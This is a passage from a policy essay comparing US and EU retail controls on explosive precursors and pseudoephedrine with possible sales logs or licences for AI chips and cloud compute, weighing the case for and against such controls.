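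Ammonium nitrate shows that serious danger does not always lead quickly to retail controls. It is mainly a fertilizer, but it was the main explosive in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Afterwards, the industry and the federal firearms and explosives agency set up a voluntary program for reporting thefts and suspicious activity, according to MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011). Studies found no way to make the fertilizer inert. The industry eventually supported a formal rule, and its spokeswoman said it was "lined up with Congress and DHS", the Department of Homeland Security.

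In December 2007, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes the rule that the department proposed in 2011. Buyers and sellers would have to register, and the government would check their names against its terrorist screening database. Sellers would have to keep records for two years and refuse anyone without a registration number and photo identification, unless a registered buyer had authorized that person to collect the order. The proposal is stricter in one respect than the pharmacy rules, which do not involve a background check on the customer.

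The fertilizer rule has never taken effect, despite the industry's support. Thirty years after the bombing and almost 18 years after Congress ordered the rule, the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed it as a long-term action, with the date of the next step "To Be Determined". The pharmacy rules had an advantage because Congress wrote the limits and most of the starting dates into the 2005 Act. The fertilizer program depended on an agency finishing a regulation, as did the unfinished identity check for cloud customers.

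By 2017 small purchases had become a bigger part of the explosives problem. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the bombings of the 1990s had used thousands of pounds of chemicals, while many recent attacks had used much smaller amounts that consumers could buy (*New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals*, 2017). They added that retail sales had not been a major focus of federal regulation. The committee compared a ban, a licence, a registry of purchases and an expansion of existing measures such as training, and found that none was clearly best.

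In *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a National Academies committee doubted that controlling ammonium nitrate alone would achieve much. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA had responded to controls on individual chemicals by changing its tactics, and it kept causing as much damage as before. The committee therefore recommended strategies that cover several chemicals at once. A limit on AI chips alone would have the same weakness, because buyers could switch to gaming cards or foreign cloud providers.

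The United States got a working retail control on pseudoephedrine but not on the fertilizer used in bombs, even though bombs are deadlier than most methamphetamine labs. One likely reason is that police recorded thousands of labs every year, in every part of the country, while large bombings were rare. If dangerous uses of compute are also rare and severe, American legislators may agree that something should be done and still leave small buyers unregulated for decades.

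### Europe's controls on the public

The European Union took a different approach to chemicals for homemade explosives. Its *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars members of the public from buying, possessing or using certain chemicals above set concentrations. A member state may issue licences for some of them, up to a higher limit, after considering the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements. The seller must check the customer's identity and licence at every sale and write the amount on the licence.

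Business customers, including part-time farmers, can still buy the restricted chemicals if they identify themselves and state the intended use. The seller can rely on the same information for a year if the customer's orders stay much the same. Sellers must keep these records for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

The EU's controls on explosives precursors are clear evidence that a democratic government will apply strict controls to individuals when small amounts are dangerous. They are weaker evidence that controls on bulk sales spread to individuals, because the EU's 2013 regulation already restricted sales to the public. The EU concluded that this regulation had not adequately kept criminals from getting the chemicals, and in 2019 it stopped member states from licensing four of them, for which it saw no legitimate private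 use. But the European controls began with individuals and continued to treat businesses more leniently, whereas pseudoephedrine controls began with bulk sales and later reached individuals.

The European system also suggests how a retail control on compute could avoid a general log. It restricts chemicals by concentration, so a shop can sell a weak solution to anyone without checking identification. The rough equivalent for compute would be a limit on the power of each chip, so that anyone could buy an ordinary graphics card but the most powerful processors would require a licence. US export rules already draw this kind of line for foreign buyers. Such a limit would be less effective for compute than for chemicals, because many weak chips can sometimes replace a strong one.

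The effects of the European rules are uncertain. The National Academies found preliminary evidence that European retail controls had reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and helped authorities investigate suspicious incidents, with some harm to industry and users. That evidence predates the 2019 regulation and does not show whether attacks decreased.

### The case for expecting retail controls

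The most persuasive reason to expect retail controls on compute is that they would be easy to introduce for cloud services. The cost of registering 750,000 shops deterred DEA in 2002, but a few large companies dominate cloud computing, and they sell online and already have their customers' names and payment details. A government could require a log of every rental without anyone having to record it by hand.

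The case for such a log will also get stronger if the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling. One serious incident involving a small customer could then persuade Congress to require a log, especially if Congress could attach the rule to a larger bill, as it did with the pharmacy logbook. Legislators would not need proof that the log would work. Congress passed the 2005 Act without good evidence that logbooks would reduce drug use, and the Act's retail rules remain in force although labs are now rare.

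### The case against

Precursor law began with compulsory records and identity checks for bulk buyers, and a federal agency was responsible for finding gaps in it. The United States has not yet taken that first step for domestic compute, which has no federal reporting rule and no such agency. Legislators who worry about small models could also regulate the models themselves, or the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, without tracking chip ownership. The case of ammonium nitrate shows that even an order from Congress and a cooperative industry may not produce a working rule.

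Timing is an even greater obstacle for chips that people own. When shops began to log cold medicine, the tablets already in people's homes hardly mattered, because meth producers constantly needed more. If a log of chip sales began only once a few chips could do serious harm, it would miss the chips people had already bought, many of which would still work. Officials would have to find and register those chips, or begin the registry years earlier, when people with only a few chips posed no danger and the public had the least reason to accept it.
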